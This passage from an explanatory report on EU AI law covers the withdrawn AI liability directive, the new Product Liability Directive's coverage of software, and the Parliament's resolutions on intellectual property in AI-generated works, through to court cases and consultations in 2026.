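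The announcement came just after a summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American pressure may have contributed but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes national governments as largely indifferent to the proposal, partly because the EU was already extending product liability to software.

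The Parliament was no longer united either. In October 2020, only 25 members had voted against a much stricter regime. In May 2025, its Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection called the directive premature and unnecessary, and urged the Legal Affairs Committee to reject it. The Commission confirmed the withdrawal in July, Euronews (2025) reported, and it became official in October.

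Incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, reopened the debate in 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian Socialist member Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new rules. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that other members asked the Commission to revive the directive, but the Commission defended its decision. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in late October that the centrist groups supporting von der Leyen disagreed among themselves. One Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in someone's house, though exploding chargers fall under product liability, which the EU did reform.

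### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The new definition of a product expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

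Under the new directive, a producer can also be liable for a defect that arises after sale from its own update, a missing security update or what a system learns in use. Courts can order producers to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if they refuse. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

If the self-driving car is defective and reached the market after that date, the three pedestrians can claim their full €3 million from its producer, because the directive has no cap. They may also be able to sue the software company if its faulty map update made the car defective. These rules are close to what the liability resolution asked for. The Parliament wanted the Commission to clarify whether digital content was a product, to treat developers and backend operators as producers, and to consider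 easing the burden of proof. But the resolution was not the only source of these changes, because the Commission had already raised the problems of software and proof in its February 2020 report.

The directive does not apply to the taxi firm unless the firm built or substantially modified the car. If the firm ignored a warning light and the car had no defect, the pedestrians depend on national law, which differs between member states. The bank's rejected applicant cannot claim under the directive either, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The directive may also not cover damage caused by an AI agent that its developer is still testing, since it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service. The Parliament's draft regulation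 had no such condition and could have made the developer pay as the agent's operator.

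## The intellectual property resolution: who owns what AI makes

Members began Séjourné's resolution by objecting that the White Paper had left out intellectual property (European Parliament, *Intellectuele-eigendomsrechten bij de ontwikkeling van technologieën op het gebied van artificiële intelligentie*, 2020, Dutch edition of the adopted text). They asked the Commission for an impact assessment and preferred a regulation to a directive for any future rules.

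Members wanted clear rights so that companies would invest in AI. They also worried that human creators might never be paid fairly if nobody could trace whose work went into an AI system's output.

### Assisted and generated creations

The resolution distinguishes human creations made with the help of AI from creations that AI generates autonomously. When an author uses AI only as a tool, existing law continues to apply. AI-generated creations raise new questions about ownership, inventorship and pay. The resolution defines neither category, but it suggests looking at the degree of human intervention, the autonomy of the AI, and the role and origin of the material used.

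Copyright protects only original works. Under the EU Court of Justice's test, a work is original only if it is its author's own intellectual creation, meaning that the author made free and creative choices that show in the result. A simple portrait photograph can qualify, because the photographer chooses the pose, the light and the framing.

Suppose a novelist plots a book, asks a chatbot to draft each chapter, then throws out half the scenes and rewrites the dialogue line by line. The book is full of her choices, so she owns the copyright. But if she leaves chapter nine exactly as the chatbot wrote it, someone who copies only that chapter can argue that he has taken nothing of hers. She could answer that the chapter follows her plot, but copyright protects expression rather than ideas, and courts were arguing about how detailed a plot must be to count as expression long before AI. The resolution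 does not address the possibility that a single book contains both assisted and generated passages.

An image made from one short prompt is easier to classify. If someone types "a lighthouse in a storm" and keeps the first result, they have chosen the subject, and the software has determined the composition, the colours and every line. The International Trademark Association's *Copyrights and Neighboring Rights of Outputs by AI Systems* (2023) describes the human contribution to a purely AI-generated output as "pressing the button". Gilbert + Tobin's *Is AI eating the world’s creativity* discusses a similar case from 2023, in which a Prague court refused to protect an image made from a text prompt. The court found that no human had created the image and that the prompt was at most an idea.

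More work on the prompts can make AI-assisted work original. *The future of IP and AI*, an article from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, notes that the Beijing Internet Court has recognised originality in AI-assisted work. The user in that case had entered a long series of prompts and adjusted the settings. No fixed number of prompts could establish originality, because it depends on whether the user's choices appear in the picture.

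### Technical creations and works of art

Members wanted intellectual property law to protect technical creations generated by AI, in order to encourage investment. But they said works created autonomously by AI might not qualify for copyright, because originality is tied to a natural person and to the creator's personality.

These positions are consistent as long as they concern different rights. A patent protects a technical invention for up to twenty years if it is new and not obvious. A valve designed by a machine can meet these requirements because, unlike a poem under copyright law, it does not have to express anyone's personality.

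Computer code does not fit this division. It is a technical creation, but EU law protects it mainly through copyright, as stated in the resolution's recitals. Members wanted programs written by an AI system alone to be protected as technical creations, and doubted that they could be protected as works.

The investment argument also supports protecting more than members wanted to protect. A company that spends €10 million on a system for composing film music has invested as much as one that spends the same amount on a system for designing valves. Machine-made valves compete with human engineers just as machine-made music competes with human composers, so members could not easily have defended treating the two differently by citing competition with people.

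The law can protect investment in a work without requiring an author. Record producers have rights in their recordings, and database makers have rights in their databases. The Parliament could have proposed a similar, shorter right for AI-generated works, but it instead asked the Commission to support common copyright rules for them if they turned out to be eligible. It did not decide whether they were.

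### An inventor must be human

Patents have no originality test, but they need an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for European patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. The European Patent Office refused the applications in January 2020, nine months before the Parliament's vote. Its Legal Board of Appeal upheld the refusals in December 2021 because an inventor must be a person with legal capacity.

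Thaler had also offered to name no inventor and to claim the patents as the owner of DABUS. The board rejected this because the right to a patent belongs to the inventor or to someone who acquired it from the inventor, and a machine has no rights to pass on.

The outcome fits the Parliament's refusal to give AI legal personality, but the resolution did not cause it. The European Patent Office is not an EU body, and its board applied the European Patent Convention, a separate treaty that the EU cannot amend by itself.

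The ruling also left companies an easy way to patent inventions made by AI. The board knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of a device from naming himself as inventor, and the office does not check whether the named person made the invention. A company with an AI-designed valve can name the engineer who ran the system. In practice, then, technical creations largely get the protection the Parliament wanted, as long as a person is named as inventor. WIPO reports the same general direction internationally, with inventions by AI alone not patentable, while those with a human contribution may be. How large the contribution must be remains unsettled.

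### Patents, secrets and human review

Most of what members said about patents restated existing law. A mathematical method is not patentable as such, but it can form part of a patentable technical invention. A better general method for training neural networks is therefore not patentable on its own, but the maker of a heart monitor that uses a neural network to detect irregular heartbeats can patent the device if it is new and inventive. Members nevertheless asked for a thorough assessment of how such patents affect AI. They noted that companies were already applying for many AI patents in the transport sector, and they feared a wave of lawsuits.

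The resolution is more useful on disclosure. An inventor receives a patent in return for describing the invention fully enough for other specialists to reproduce it. Such a description is difficult to write when even the developer cannot explain how a system reaches its results. The alternative is a trade secret, which needs no description and lasts as long as the company keeps the invention secret. WIPO's *The AI and IP landscape* asks whether high thresholds for human contribution would push companies towards secrecy, which would leave the public knowing less about AI.

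Secrecy also makes products harder to inspect. The ethics resolution could have forced developers to hand over source code, but the intellectual property resolution asked the Commission to find ways to test products, for example one module at a time, without exposing trade secrets or making the products easy to copy. The two requests are compatible if only the authorities see the code, but neither resolution says so.

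Members also insisted that AI must not replace case-by-case human review in registering rights or deciding liability for infringement. A trademark office could use software to find similar logos, but an examiner would have to decide whether a new logo is too close to an existing one. INTA's *IP Rights and AI* (2020) reports that the text included provisions on registration and enforcement that the association had sought. The AI Act did not make human review a specific duty in this area, since its list of high-risk uses leaves out trademark and patent examination. The EU's 2019 copyright directive already required human review of complaints about uploads that large platforms had blocked.

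### Permission for the material AI uses

Under the resolution, only people or companies that had lawfully created an AI-generated work could own rights in it. If the work used copyrighted material, the copyright owners also had to have given permission, unless an exception to copyright applied.

That exception could remove much of the condition. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 of the 2019 directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose, even commercially, unless the rightholder has opted out, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. Members said existing exceptions, including this one, should govern AI's use of copyrighted works. They did not say whether training an AI model counts as text and data mining.

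Assume that it does, and that a developer trains a model on a million novels, half of which carry a valid opt-out. The developer needs no permission for the other half. If it ignores the opt-outs, a songwriter who later uses the model to generate a song would own no rights in it under the Parliament's condition, although she could not have known what the developer copied. Copyright law usually treats ownership of a new work separately from whether making it infringed an earlier one. In many countries, someone who translates a novel without permission owns rights in the translation but may not publish it. The Parliament's condition would have denied the songwriter rights because of the developer's breach, without compensating the novelists.

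Members also made a less prominent suggestion that was better suited to the problem: auditable records of the data used over an AI system's life could make it easier to trace copyrighted works and protect their owners.

### From the Commission's action plan to the AI Act

On 25 November 2020, five weeks after the vote, the Commission published an action plan on intellectual property. Like Parliament, it distinguished AI-assisted from AI-generated creations and took the view that AI systems should not count as authors or inventors. AI4Media's *Intellectual property rights in AI initiatives* lists aims that the plan shares with the resolution, such as harmonised, future-proof standards and an environment that favours creativity. Such general aims are weak evidence that the resolution influenced the plan, and the Commission had little time to act on it in five weeks.

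The Commission had also ordered a study of copyright and patents by Hartmann, Allan, Hugenholtz and colleagues, which is summarised in *AI and EU Intellectual Property Policy* (2020). The study examined weather forecasting, journalism and pharmaceutical research. It used the single term "AI-assisted outputs" for anything generated by AI or with its help, which covered both of the Parliament's categories. It found existing law broadly suitable, so the Commission had little reason to propose new rights.

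According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, the Parliament responded to the action plan with a resolution on 11 November 2021. In it, the Parliament also urged member states to put the 2019 copyright directive into national law without delay. The initial draft of the resolution did not cite Séjourné's text. Marcos Ros Sempere, a Spanish Socialist, proposed adding a reference to it, as Parltrack's *57 Amendments of Marcos ROS SEMPERE related to 2021/2007(INI)* (2021) shows.

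By then the Commission had published the AI Act proposal. Its explanatory memorandum mentioned that the Parliament had adopted a resolution on copyright, but the proposal gave AI developers no copyright duties. The debate changed once ChatGPT had made generative AI, which produces text, images or music, popular. In June 2023 the Parliament asked for public summaries of the copyrighted material used in training.

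Article 53 of the AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice with a chapter on copyright, followed by a template for the summary. In the template, developers list the main data sets and the most heavily scraped websites, so a novelist may learn that a developer used a large collection of books but not whether it included hers.

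The summary resembles the auditable records that members suggested in 2020, but the Act's recitals cite only the ethics resolution. The spread of generative AI explains the new duty better than one clause in an earlier opinion.

### The Parliament returns to the question

Voss drafted the Parliament's next major text on copyright and AI, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, adopted on 10 March 2026. It settles the point left open in 2020 by stating that content generated entirely by AI that does not meet the usual criteria for copyright should stay in the public domain, so anyone would be free to use the lighthouse image.

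Members had also changed their minds about inputs. In 2020 they were content to apply the existing exceptions, but in 2026 they called current law insufficient for licensing and the opt-out system often impractical. They wanted an itemised list of every protected work used, and said that information about third-party content was not a trade secret. If a developer failed to meet these transparency duties in full, they wanted the law to presume that it had used the works unless it proved otherwise. Members also asked the Commission to examine payment for past use, but opposed a global licence for a flat fee.

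Like the 2020 resolution, this text is an own-initiative resolution. It cites the 2020 resolution among about thirty documents listed at the start, but none of its numbered demands refers to that resolution. Its demand for an itemised list responds to the weakness of the summary the AI Act requires.

### The courts and the Commission in 2026

Like Company v Google is the first case on generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued over how Google's Gemini chatbot used its articles. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published his opinion, which advises the judges but does not bind them.

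Szpunar considered the questions on training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, but he answered them anyway. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises his view that the text and data mining exception generally permits training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

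Szpunar's advice on chatbot answers was less favourable to Google. Gemini can retrieve news articles in real time and use them to write a reply. The claim involves a story about bringing dolphins to Lake Balaton (Quintais, *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company*, Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026). In Szpunar's view, a chatbot can report the facts about the dolphins because nobody owns the news. It may infringe the publisher's rights if it gets round a paywall, or if it reuses the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. He would hold the provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken credible and effective steps against it.

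Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) emphasised the risk to Google, but the passage on training would be good news for most AI developers if the judges adopted it. The judges have not ruled yet, and two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending. Szpunar's legal framework consists of two EU copyright directives and Hungarian law, and does not include the 2020 resolution.

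National courts have been harder on developers. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics its models had memorised, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover the memorisation. *Ellopott szellemi tulajdon* (Euronews, August 2026) reported that a German court had also ruled against the music generator Suno.

Political pressure for new legislation is growing. In November 2026, Germany and ten other member states urged the Commission to propose it (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). On 1 December, the Parliament's culture committee voted by 21 votes, with 3 abstentions, to adopt a recommendation that the EU's AI strategy for the cultural sector put human creativity first (Schlinger, *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*, 2026).

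The Commission has so far only consulted. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) describes the Commission's autumn consultation, which also covers online piracy, payments to musicians and scientific research. The European Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has separate pages on licensing and enforcement and on AI imitations of performers, but none on who should own what AI makes.
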